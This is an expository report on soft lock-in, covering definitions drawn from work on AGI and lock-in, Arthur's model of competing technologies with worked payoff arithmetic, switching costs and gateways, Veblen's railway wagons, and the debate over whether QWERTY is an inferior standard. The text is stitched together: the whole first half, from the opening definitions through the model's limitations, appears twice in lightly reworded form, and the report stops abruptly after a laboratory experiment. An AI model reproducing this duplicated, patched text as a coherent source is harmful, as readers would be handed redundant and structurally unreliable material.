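# Soft lock-in: how standards, AI models and culture can become fixed without anyone enforcing them

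## What soft lock-in means and how it arises

Soft lock-in occurs when a standard, technology or set of norms persists without any authority enforcing it, either because it is too difficult or expensive to abandon or because people keep learning it from one another. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s, when Paul David and W. Brian Arthur asked why some techniques stay in use long after the conditions that favoured them have passed. David's main example was the QWERTY keyboard, which economists still argue over. The economist Thorstein Veblen had made a similar observation in 1915, when he mocked the small wagons on British railways, which the country kept because its sidings and loading gear had developed around them. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to internet protocols, AI models and customs passed down over generations.

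A group of friends who all use one messaging app shows soft lock-in on a small scale. No rule stops any of them from switching to a better app, but nobody does because the others would not be there. A school uniform, by contrast, lasts because teachers send home pupils who turn up without it. This is enforced lock-in, which an agent or institution deliberately maintains against attempts to change it. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine removing the enforcer. If the school stopped checking, pupils would start wearing other clothes within days, whereas the messaging app has no enforcer to remove. Many real cases mix the two. Police will stop a driver on the wrong side of the road, but oncoming traffic would probably keep most drivers on the correct side even without police.

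*What is lock-in*, an essay from the group Formation Research, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord draws a similar distinction between possible bad futures. In his "undesired dystopia", people do not want the world they live in but can hardly coordinate to change it, while in his "enforced dystopia" a small group wants that world and imposes it on everyone else. Most soft lock-in is harmless or useful, though. It can also be deliberate. A company may give its product away for a year so that customers will later find it hard to leave, even though the company does nothing to force them to stay.

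### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives a definition that covers both kinds. The paper studies what artificial general intelligence (AI that could do more or less any intellectual work people do) might make permanent. On its definition, a feature of the world locks in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, when far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of.

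The definition concerns only probabilities, so it covers any cause that reduces the uncertainty, whether that is a dictator or a few hundred people buying the same machine. MacAskill's own list of mechanisms emphasises enforcement, with examples such as AI-enforced constitutions and rulers who never die, but the definition doesn't require it.

MacAskill thinks a society's ability to leave its current state is a poor test of lock-in, because rulers who keep a society as it is could always change their minds but won't. Similarly, each of the friends is free to leave the messaging app. He also points out that lock-in comes in degrees, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable". The locked-in feature may also keep changing, as when a society locks in to a narrow range of paths such as a cycle of boom and bust.

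*What is lock-in* defines lock-in simply as a feature of the world that stays stable for a long time, and counts the Great Wall of China as an example. That definition is too broad for this report because it includes things that last because they are physically durable. Soft lock-in involves people who could act differently but do not, year after year.

### What holds people to an old choice

Soft lock-in is one form of path dependence. Puffert's survey article *Path dependence* defines path dependence as economic outcomes depending on the path of earlier outcomes, not just on current conditions. Several quite different mechanisms can produce soft lock-in.

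The simplest cause of soft lock-in is sunk investment. A household with a working oil boiler does not replace it as soon as another kind of heating becomes cheaper overall, because it has already paid for the boiler and now pays only for the fuel. Puffert considers this the least interesting form of path dependence, since it ends when the equipment wears out. Lock-in lasts much longer when the parts of a system depend on one another. A railway almost never replaces all its track and wheels at once, so new wheels have to fit the old track and new track has to fit the old wheels. The design therefore stays in use even after all the original parts have been replaced.

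Switching costs are what a user must spend or lose to move from one option to another. A firm that changes its accounting software has to convert its records and retrain its staff, even if the new program is free. Farrell and Klemperer write in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that these costs make it harder for customers to change suppliers when a rival becomes more efficient, and give suppliers market power over their existing customers. Companies therefore compete hard for customers before they are locked in, with introductory offers and price wars. Farrell and Klemperer judge that this early competition can adequately replace ordinary competition between compatible products, and is sometimes fiercer.

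Under increasing returns, an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. This can happen on the supply side because makers learn from experience. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved rapidly once designers had actual flights to learn from. It can also happen because each user gains from others using the same thing, which economists call a network effect. The usual example is video recorders. In the 1980s, rental shops stocked more films for the system that more households owned, and new buyers chose the system with more films. Puffert cautions that the rental market grew up only after VHS already had a strong lead over its rival Betamax, so the network effect explains why Betamax disappeared but not how VHS got ahead.

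Social learning can lock in a practice even when there is no visible penalty for abandoning it. A child who begins counting on the thumb because her parents do would lose nothing by beginning on the index finger, but she may never think of it. In other cases there is a mild reward for doing as others do. *The structure of invention* (2007) describes how one of several practices can gain adherents partly by chance, after which other members of the community find it advantageous to conform, until the practice locks in as a social pattern. The direction of clock hands may be an example, since the direction itself had no obvious benefit. On the clock face that the painter Paolo Uccello made for Florence cathedral in 1443, the direction was anticlockwise, and that convention died out only after about 1550.

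### Arthur's model of two technologies

Arthur used a model simple enough to run with a coin to show how strongly increasing returns alone can shape a market. Economists cite his 1989 article "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events", but *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) already contained the full argument. He starts with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for left or right. At first they drive on both sides. Once chance, perhaps a dog running into the road, puts one side far enough ahead, everyone else chooses that side too.

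In the model proper, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order. Half of them, the R-type, prefer A, and the other half, the S-type, prefer B. An adopter's favourite has a base payoff of 10 and the other technology a base payoff of 8. Each earlier adopter of a technology then adds 0.1 to its payoff for the next person, whichever type that person is. If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, the payoffs are:

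- R-type: 10 + 0.1 × n_A from A, and 8 + 0.1 × n_B from B
- S-type: 8 + 0.1 × n_A from A, and 10 + 0.1 × n_B from B

| Earlier adopters of A and B | R-type: A against B | S-type: A against B | What the S-type chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 10 against 8 | 8 against 10 | B |
| 50 and 40 | 15 against 12 | 13 against 14 | B |
| 60 and 40 | 16 against 12 | 14 against 14 | either (a tie) |
| 61 and 40 | 16.1 against 12 | 14.1 against 14 | A |

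An S-type chooses A, despite preferring B, when 8 + 0.1 × n_A exceeds 10 + 0.1 × n_B, which happens once A leads by more than 20 adopters. That threshold is the strength of the preference (2) divided by the benefit each adopter adds (0.1). Beyond it, every later arrival, R-type or S-type, chooses A, so the lead can only grow. The same happens in reverse if B gets that far ahead.

Until then each newcomer simply takes her favourite, and the lead goes up by one or down by one with equal probability. It is a random walk, like the running score of a coin-tossing game, which stops when it reaches 21 on either side. For a walk of this kind the average number of steps is the product of the two distances, 21 × 21, or 441 adopters. (This supposes that someone facing a tie goes with her own taste. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical restatement, settles ties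 at random, and the average then drops to about 414.)

A's chance of taking the market shifts long before the race ends. It is 50% with no lead, 74% (31 in 42) with a lead of 10, and 100% with a lead of 21. This is the fall in uncertainty that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, and here it happens adopter by adopter, with nobody in charge. Market shares would be a poor warning of it. If the race ends after 441 adopters, the split is 231 to 210, so the winner has only about 52% of the users when the loser can no longer win.

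Weaker network effects delay lock-in but don't prevent it. If each adopter added only 0.05, the lead would have to exceed 40, and the average wait would rise to 1,681 adopters (41 × 41).

This kind of lock-in depends on increasing returns. With constant returns, where earlier adopters make no difference, each type of adopter keeps to its favourite and the market tends towards an even split. The same happens under diminishing returns, where popularity makes a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as good dam sites run out. In both cases the accidents of who adopts first average out, but under increasing returns they decide the outcome. Arthur concluded that we should be slow to explain a technology's success by its superiority.

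In the example so far, neither technology is better than the other. In a second version, Arthur showed how a market can settle on the worse one. Everyone now has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter. The first person chooses A because 10 is more than 4. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and also chooses A, and so does everyone after them, so B never gets a user. But after 90 adoptions A is worth 19, while B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it instead.

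The article eventually became a standard reference. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, an introduction to a reprint, the social scientist Scott Page credits it with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions, when most economists had taken this as a general rule. The theory became popular in Silicon Valley in the 1990s. Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, says on the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page, "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas."

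### What the model leaves out

So clean a result depends on strong assumptions, several of which fail in ordinary markets.

Arthur assumed that a technology's benefit keeps growing with each new user. If the benefit instead stops growing at 100 users and both technologies get that far, every later S-type gets 18 from A and 20 from B and so chooses B, while every R-type chooses A, and the two share the market permanently. If the benefit stops growing before a technology has 20 users, lock-in cannot happen, because the network is never worth as much as the difference in taste. Arthur himself noted that technologies can share a market when returns level off. To judge whether a real product could lock in, one therefore has to know how much the ten-thousandth user adds for the next one, which for some products may be close to nothing.

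His adopters also know exactly how many people use each technology. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, observe that in a large market a lead of a given size is a small percentage of all users, so newcomers may not notice it and follow their own taste instead. They conclude that lock-in is easier to prevent in larger markets. But in their simulations, an established lock-in usually survives even very large changes in the strength of the network effects.

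Adopters in the model don't look ahead. Each must choose on arrival and benefits only from earlier adoptions. With real standards, people try to guess what others will choose later. Arthur expected this to make lock-in worse, because if people believe a standard will win, even on thin evidence, that can be enough to make it win.

The most serious objection to the model is that it assumes nobody coordinates or owns the technologies. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1995 that an owner who could foresee B's later value would sell it below cost at first and recover the money afterwards. This works in the second version of the model, at least if the owner acts early. Paying the first 20 adopters a total of about 63 units would bring B to the point where people choose it without being paid. After 100 people have adopted A, the owner would have to pay 54 adopters a total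 of about 435 units. Puffert replies that in the cases economists cite, people could not foresee the payoffs when it would have been cheap to act. I find it hard to decide between the two positions on theory alone, because the answer depends on how much people knew and when.

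## What soft lock-in means and how it arises

Soft lock-in occurs when a standard, a technology or a set of norms persists without any authority enforcing it, either because leaving it would take too much money or effort, or because people keep learning it from one another. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s, when Paul David and W. Brian Arthur asked why some techniques stay in use long after the conditions that favoured them have passed. David's main example was the QWERTY keyboard, which economists still argue over. The economist Thorstein Veblen had made the same observation in 1915, when he mocked the small wagons on British railways, which the country kept because its sidings and loading gear had been built around them. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to internet protocols, AI models and customs handed down over generations.

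A group of friends who all use one messaging app shows soft lock-in on a small scale. Any of them could install a better app, and no rule forbids it, but nobody bothers because the others would not be there. A school uniform, by contrast, lasts because teachers send home pupils who turn up without it. This is enforced lock-in, which an agent or institution deliberately maintains against attempts to change it. Imagining that the enforcer is gone helps to tell the two apart. If the school stopped checking, pupils would wear other clothes within days, whereas the messaging app has no enforcer to remove. Many real cases mix the two. Police stop drivers who are on the wrong side of the road, but oncoming traffic would probably keep most drivers in their lane even without police.

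*What is lock-in*, an essay from the group Formation Research, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord draws a similar line between possible bad futures. In his "undesired dystopia", people do not want the world they live in but can hardly coordinate to change it. In his "enforced dystopia", a small group wants that world and imposes it on everyone else. Much soft lock-in, however, is harmless or useful. Some is also deliberate. A company may give its product away for a year so that customers will later find it hard to leave, and after that it does not need to enforce anything to keep them.

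### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives a definition that covers both kinds. The study examines what artificial general intelligence (AI that could do more or less any intellectual work people do) might make permanent. Under its definition, a feature of the world locks in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, when far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of.

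The definition concerns only probabilities, so it doesn't specify what reduced the uncertainty. A dictator could reduce it, and so could a few hundred people buying the same machine. MacAskill's list of mechanisms emphasises enforcement, with examples such as AI-enforced constitutions and rulers who never die, but the definition doesn't require it.

MacAskill thinks a society's ability to leave its current state is a poor test of lock-in, because rulers who keep a society as it is could always change their minds but won't. Similarly, each of the friends could leave the messaging app but doesn't. He also points out that lock-in is a matter of degree, since there is no exact threshold for "notable" uncertainty. A society might also lock in to a narrow range of paths that involve continuing change, such as a cycle of boom and bust.

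*What is lock-in* defines lock-in simply as a feature of the world staying stable for a long time, and accepts the Great Wall of China as an example. That definition is too broad for this report because it includes things like the wall, which lasts because stone is durable. Soft lock-in involves people who could act differently but continue not to for years.

### What holds people to an old choice

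Soft lock-in is one form of path dependence. Puffert's survey article *Path dependence* defines path dependence to mean that economic outcomes depend on the path of earlier outcomes, not just on current conditions. Several quite different mechanisms can produce soft lock-in.

The simplest cause of soft lock-in is sunk investment. A household with a working oil boiler does not replace it as soon as another kind of heating becomes cheaper overall, because it has already paid for the boiler and now pays only for the fuel. Puffert considers this the least interesting form of path dependence, since it ends when the equipment wears out. Lock-in lasts much longer where the parts of a system depend on one another. A railway almost never renews all its track and wheels at once, so each new wheel has to fit the old track and each new rail has to fit the old wheels, and the design stays in use even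 after all the original parts have been replaced.

Switching costs are what a user must spend or lose to move from one option to another. A firm that changes its accounting software has to convert its records and retrain its staff, even if the new program is free. Farrell and Klemperer write in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that these costs hinder customers from changing suppliers when a rival becomes more efficient, and give suppliers market power over existing customers. Companies know this, so they compete hard to win customers before lock-in, with introductory offers and price wars. Farrell and Klemperer judge that this early competition can adequately replace ordinary competition between compatible products, and can even be fiercer.

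With increasing returns, an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Sometimes this happens because producers learn from experience. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved rapidly once designers had actual flights to learn from. Sometimes it happens because each user gains from others using the same thing, which economists call a network effect. Video recorders are the usual example. Rental shops stocked more films for the system that more households owned, and new buyers chose the system with more films. Puffert cautions that the rental market grew up only after VHS already had a strong lead over its rival Betamax. The network effect therefore explains why Betamax disappeared, but not how VHS got ahead.

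Social learning can keep a practice in place even when people would lose nothing obvious by abandoning it. A child who starts counting on her thumb because her parents do could just as easily start on her index finger, but she may never think of it. In other cases, people benefit from doing as others do. *The structure of invention* (2007) describes a process in which one of several practices gains adherents, partly by chance, and other members of the community then find it advantageous to conform, until the practice locks in as a social pattern. The direction of clock hands may be an example, since neither direction has an obvious advantage in itself. The hands turned anticlockwise on the clock face that Paolo Uccello painted in Florence cathedral in 1443, and that convention died out only after about 1550.

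### Arthur's model of two technologies

Arthur used a model simple enough to simulate with coin tosses to show that increasing returns alone can lock a market into one technology. Economists cite his 1989 article, "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events", but he had already laid out the argument in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). There he starts with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for left or right. At first they drive on both sides. Once chance, perhaps a dog running into the road, puts one side far enough ahead, everybody else adopts it.

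In the model proper, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order. Half of them, the R-type, prefer A, and the other half, the S-type, prefer B. An adopter's favourite has a base payoff of 10 and the other technology a base payoff of 8. Each earlier adopter of a technology then adds 0.1 to its payoff for the next person, whichever type that person is. If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, the payoffs are:

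- R-type: 10 + 0.1 × n_A from A, and 8 + 0.1 × n_B from B
- S-type: 8 + 0.1 × n_A from A, and 10 + 0.1 × n_B from B

| Earlier adopters of A and B | R-type: A against B | S-type: A against B | What the S-type chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 10 against 8 | 8 against 10 | B |
| 50 and 40 | 15 against 12 | 13 against 14 | B |
| 60 and 40 | 16 against 12 | 14 against 14 | either (a tie) |
| 61 and 40 | 16.1 against 12 | 14.1 against 14 | A |

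An S-type chooses A over B, her favourite, when 8 + 0.1 × n_A exceeds 10 + 0.1 × n_B, which happens once A leads by more than 20 adopters. That threshold is the strength of her preference (2) divided by the benefit each adopter adds (0.1). Beyond it, both types choose A, so A's lead keeps growing and no later arrival chooses B. The same happens in reverse if B gets that far ahead.

Until then each newcomer simply takes her favourite, and the lead goes up by one or down by one with equal probability. It is a random walk, like the running score of a coin-tossing game, which stops when it reaches 21 on either side. For a walk of this kind the average number of steps is the product of the two distances, 21 × 21, or 441 adopters. (This supposes that someone facing a tie goes with her own taste. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical restatement, settles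 ties at random, and the average then drops to about 414.)

The odds shift long before the race ends. With no lead, A has an even chance of taking the market. With a lead of 10, its chance is 31 in 42, or 74%, and with a lead of 21 it is certain to win. This is the fall in uncertainty that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, and here it happens one adopter at a time, with nobody in charge. Lock-in would be hard to see coming from market shares. If the race ends after 441 adopters, the split is 231 to 210, so the winner has only about 52% of users when the loser can no longer win.

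Weaker network effects delay lock-in but don't prevent it. If each adopter added only 0.05, the lead would have to exceed 40, and the average wait would rise to 1,681 adopters (41 × 41).

This process depends on increasing returns. With constant returns, earlier adoptions don't affect later ones, so each type of adopter chooses the technology it prefers and the market tends towards an even split. The same happens with diminishing returns, where a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as good dam sites run out. Chance differences in who adopts first average out in both cases, but they decide the outcome under increasing returns. Arthur therefore concluded that historians should be slow to explain a technology's success by its superiority.

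So far, neither technology has been better than the other. In a second version of Arthur's example, the market settles on the one that is worse in the long run. Everyone now has the same tastes. A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter. The first person compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and also chooses A. Everyone after them does the same, so B never gets a user. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it instead.

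The 1989 article became a standard reference. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, a short assessment of the article, Page writes that the prevailing logic in economics had been that markets choose the best technology, and credits Arthur with showing that this holds only under certain conditions. By the 1990s, the theory had become popular in Silicon Valley. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, as saying, "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas."

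### What the model leaves out

So clean a result depends on strong assumptions, several of which fail in ordinary markets.

Arthur assumed that the benefit of a technology keeps growing with its number of users. If the benefit instead stops growing at 100 users, and both technologies get that far, every later S-type would get 18 from A and 20 from B and so chooses B, while every R-type chooses A. The two technologies then share the market permanently. If the benefit stops growing before a technology has 20 users, lock-in cannot happen, because the network is never worth as much as the difference in taste. Arthur himself noted that technologies can share a market when returns level off. To apply this to a real product, one has to know how much the ten-thousandth user adds to its value for the next user, which may be close to nothing for some products.

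His adopters also know exactly how many people use each technology. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, observe that a lead of a given size is a smaller percentage of all users in a larger market, so newcomers may struggle to judge the lead and may follow their own taste instead. They conclude that lock-in is easier to prevent in larger markets. But in their simulations, an established lock-in usually survives even very large changes in the strength of the network effects.

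In the model, each adopter must choose on arrival, without looking ahead, and benefits only from earlier adoptions. With real standards, people try to guess what others will choose later. Arthur expected this to worsen lock-in, because people's belief that a standard will win can be enough to make it win, even when they have little evidence for it.

The model also leaves out coordination and ownership of the technologies, which critics consider a more damaging omission. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1995 that an owner who could foresee B's later value would sell it below cost at first and recover the money afterwards. Calculations from the second version of the model support their argument, at least if the owner acts early. Payments totalling about 63 units, spread over the first 20 adopters, would bring B to the point where people choose it without being paid.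 After 100 people have adopted A, the owner would have to pay 54 adopters a total of about 435 units. Puffert replies that in the cases economists cite, people could not foresee the payoffs. Theory alone cannot settle this, because the answer depends heavily on what people knew and when.

### When a replacement pays

In Arthur's model, adopters keep whatever they first chose. The model therefore explains why newcomers follow the leader, but it doesn't cover whether people who already use an old standard would give it up. Switching can be worthwhile for all of these users together but not for one alone, or the reverse.

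A user gains by moving alone if the new standard with one user on it, minus the switching cost, is worth more than the old standard with everybody on it. All users gain by moving together if the same is true when everybody is on the new standard.

Suppose 100 people all use an old standard. It is worth 10 to each of them, plus 0.1 for every user on it, including themselves, so each gets 20. A new standard is worth 15, plus the same 0.1 per user.

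| Situation | Everyone stays | One user moves alone | Everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching costs 2 | 20 | 13.1 | 23 |
| Switching costs 6 | 20 | 9.1 | 19 |
| Switching costs 2, with a perfect converter | 20 | 23 | 23 |

With a switching cost of 2, a joint move would leave everyone better off by 3, but whoever goes first loses 6.9, so everyone waits. Once 35 people have moved, the next one gains by following, and the rest will move without persuasion. A sponsor could cover the losses of those 35 for 122.5 units, well under the 300 that the whole group stands to gain, but only someone who can collect a share of the 300 has a reason to pay. A subsidy that is too small fails, as Arthur warned. An offer of 5 to anyone who moves attracts nobody, because the first mover would still lose 1.9, while an offer of 7 is enough to attract everybody.

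If the switching cost rises to 6, people lose even if they all switch together. They are then right to stay with the old standard, and it persists without any failure of coordination. From outside, this looks identical to a coordination failure, which is one reason economists have so easily disagreed about particular cases.

Waiting for the old equipment to wear out does not help much either, because even if switching cost nothing, a lone mover's benefit would fall from 20 to 15.1. A gateway, a converter that lets users of incompatible standards work together, helps more. With a perfect gateway, the first mover can still reach all 99 others and gains 3 immediately. An imperfect gateway is enough if it preserves about 70% of the benefit of being connected to them.

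Veblen's wagons show the same problem in a real industry. Puffert reports studies by Scott, who estimated that larger, modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as suited to small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from such deliveries. The railways would have saved little until a large proportion of the old wagons had been removed. Many wagons also belonged to the collieries, and the railways were legally obliged to carry these at set rates or pay heavy compensation. The lock-in was therefore only partly soft, since it also rested on law. The old wagons disappeared only after the state nationalised the railways and mines following the Second World War.

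Three questions matter for any standard or custom that has lasted: what holds it in place, who would pay for a change and whether they would also gain from it, and what could end it. The cause matters because a converter that overcomes a network effect does nothing about a habit. The lock-in may end because an owner can move everyone at once, or because of something nobody planned. For example, farmers who want to fight pests with predatory insects often cannot, because chemicals drift over from the neighbours' fields and persuading every neighbour to stop spraying costs too much. In some places, this pattern ended when a new pest arrived, or an old one that had become resistant to the spray.

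## Whether QWERTY shows that inferior standards persist

The QWERTY keyboard layout is the standard example in economics of a bad choice that became permanent. People have certainly kept the layout for about 150 years, through several generations of machines. It is much less clear that another layout is better, or better by enough to justify the trouble of switching.

### How the layout arose and spread

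Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His early models had keys in alphabetical order. Each key swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist could not see it, and neighbouring bars tended to jam when they rose one soon after another. Sholes kept rearranging the keys, and by late 1872 he had something close to QWERTY. In 1873 his partner and financier, James Densmore, placed the manufacturing rights with Remington, the arms maker.

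In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) reject the popular story that Sholes wanted to slow typists down. They read about 600 of the partners' letters and other papers, in which speed is a frequent concern. They argue that he placed typebars next to each other only if their letters rarely occur together in English. Typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* (145,000 words) would make neighbouring bars strike in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with the layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936. These counts don't measure typing speed, but they suggest that QWERTY suited its first machine well. The letters rarely mention the layout, however, so Galbraith and Kay have to infer Sholes's reasoning from the layout itself. According to a forum summary of *QWERTY wasn't designed to solve type bar jamming*, Sholes instead adapted the keys for telegraph operators typing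 out incoming Morse code.

Densmore was one of the first people to switch layouts. In a letter typed on the new machine in November 1872, he complained that he had "to unlearn as well as learn", but by the end of the letter he was getting used to it. Switching became much harder in the late 1880s with touch typing, in which typists use all their fingers and memorize where the keys are. Instructors developed the method mainly on Remington's keyboard.

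Until then, QWERTY had been far from dominant. In 1880 the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. The Hammond and Blickensderfer typewriters came with a rival layout, the "Ideal", whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

### David's three conditions

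David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, explained this convergence by three features of the typing business.

One was technical interrelatedness, meaning that a keyboard is useful to a typist only if its layout matches the one they have memorized. Offices bought the machines but had little reason to pay for training in a better layout, since typists could take that skill to another firm.

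The second was economies of scale. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave other offices more reason to buy the machines. David compared this to repeatedly drawing a ball from an urn and returning it with another of the same colour. As in Arthur's model, one option can end up with almost everything.

The third was quasi-irreversible investment. By the 1890s a manufacturer could change its keyboard cheaply, but a trained typist could not easily change her habits, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

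None of these conditions requires QWERTY to be worse than its rivals, but David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His main evidence was that typists using Dvorak's layout held most of the world speed records, and that US Navy experiments in the 1940s found that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

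### The typing studies

Liebowitz and Margolis, the critics of Arthur's model, challenged this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and in a shorter version, *Typing Errors* (1996), published in the magazine Reason. They had searched several major libraries for the Navy's report before finding a copy at an organisation called Dvorak International.

In the Navy study of 1944, 14 typists practised on Dvorak keyboards for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen by 75%, from 32 to 56 words per minute. A comparison group of 18 typists, who started at 29 words per minute, received further training on QWERTY and improved by 28%.

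But the two groups were not comparable. The report doesn't explain how the Navy chose either group, and it gives intelligence and dexterity scores only for the Dvorak typists. It also measured progress differently. It compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak group, but the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for the QWERTY group, because three typists had started with a net score of zero. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Using the zero scores might have exaggerated the gain, but a fair comparison needed the same method for both groups.

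Dvorak also had a personal interest in the result. He owned the patent and had received at least $130,000 for his earlier keyboard research. He was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak had conducted the experiment himself.

Strong ran his own test for the US General Services Administration in the mid-1950s. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day, and they needed well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. Two later studies that Reason describes also found much smaller gains than the Navy had.

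| Study | Training on Dvorak | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 83 hours | 75% above starting speed |
| Strong, mid-1950s | over 100 hours | back to old QWERTY speed |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 104 hours | 2.6% above old QWERTY speed |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | 100 hours | up to 97.6% of old QWERTY speed |

With the 2.6% gain in hourly output at Western Electric, a typist would need about 4,000 hours of typing to make up for 104 hours of practice. That is roughly two years of full-time typing, or over ten years at an hour a day. An experienced typist could therefore be right to keep QWERTY even if Dvorak were slightly better.

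These studies were small (Western Electric tested six people) and covered only people who could already type. Beginners have nothing to unlearn, so even a slight advantage would be worthwhile for them. Dvorak claimed that beginners learned his layout faster, but he compared pupils at a University of Chicago school with older pupils at ordinary high schools, and the two groups took different tests. Ergonomic studies of hand and finger movements estimate the difference between the layouts at a few percentage points at most. The Dvorak layout may be a little better, but nobody has shown that it is much better.

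Liebowitz and Margolis add that if retraining had paid for itself in ten days, it would have returned about 2,200% a year, which large employers would probably not have ignored. This also weakens David's point about staff taking their training elsewhere, since an employer would break even after keeping a typist for only two weeks. The machines were also available. Time magazine reported that most typewriter manufacturers offered the Dvorak keyboard but had sold only 1,000 machines with it.

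Liebowitz and Margolis's evidence from the 1880s is less conclusive. In the usual story, QWERTY owed its success to a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888, when Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, happened to use a Remington. They found reports of many other contests and other touch typists. McGurrin won in New York that August with 95.8 words per minute to May Orr's 95.2. A few months later, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words per minute on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. Liebowitz and Margolis infer that other keyboards competed with QWERTY and could not surpass it. But Osborne's speed suggests that at least one of them could match it, although the contests may have used different texts. The reports show that QWERTY didn't win through one lucky contest, but they don't show that it won because it was faster.

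### When persistence counts as a market failure

Liebowitz and Margolis also questioned what would follow if QWERTY did turn out to be worse. Their encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* (1998) separates three degrees of path dependence:

- **First-degree:** an early choice persists but does no harm. Someone who parts his hair on the left as a boy may do so all his life.
- **Second-degree:** people come to regret the choice, but they could not have known better when they made it, and changing it now is costly.
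- **Third-degree:** the outcome is worse than an alternative that people could have recognised and achieved, at a cost below the benefit.

On this view, only a third-degree error, the avoidable kind, is a market failure. The economist Dick Langlois applied the same test in *QWERTY in the Long Run* (2009), his review of a later defence of David by Andreas Reinstaller and Werner Hölzl. He judged that their defence failed.

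The test is reasonable for judging whether a government should have intervened, because every real arrangement looks poor beside one that costs nothing to set up. But it can also exclude a loss that people really suffer. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 100 people would gain 300 units in total by switching together. If organising the switch costs 250 units, their failure to switch is an avoidable error. If it costs 350, the test does not count this failure as inefficient, although the users are stuck with the same standard and would gain just as much from the other one. The legal scholar Mark Roe's rival scale does include such cases, since its strongest category covers highly inefficient paths that society cannot correct.

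The typing studies also can't show that settling on QWERTY in the 1890s was an avoidable error, because they compare it with Dvorak, which did not exist then. That would require evidence that the Ideal or another existing layout was clearly better and that buyers could have known it. David's case doesn't provide this evidence, and the Navy's figures could not have provided it even if they had been reliable. In a later reply, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David argued that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than his critics had presumed.

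QWERTY can be path dependent without being a mistake. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, found strong support for David's and Arthur's view that particular historical circumstances shaped the layout's development. In later work, he and Galbraith described QWERTY as a clever solution and disputed its use as the model case of an inferior standard. These findings are compatible in that a layout can solve the problem of jamming typebars very well and then outlast the typebars because people have learned it.

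### A laboratory test

In "The Quest for QWERTY" (2009), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested experimentally whether people get stuck on a worse option. Eighty participants played in groups of four, over sets of 15 periods, according to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university at the time. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was available for the first five periods, and participants could choose between two platforms in each period after that. No group got stuck on the worse platform in any of the sixty contests, according to an excerpt from the paper in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of such lock-in lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

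The players faced a real coordination problem. In one version, each earned 9 points after fees if all four used the better platform and 7 if all four used the worse one, but a player who moved to the better platform alone earned only 1. Even so, groups soon moved to the better platform.

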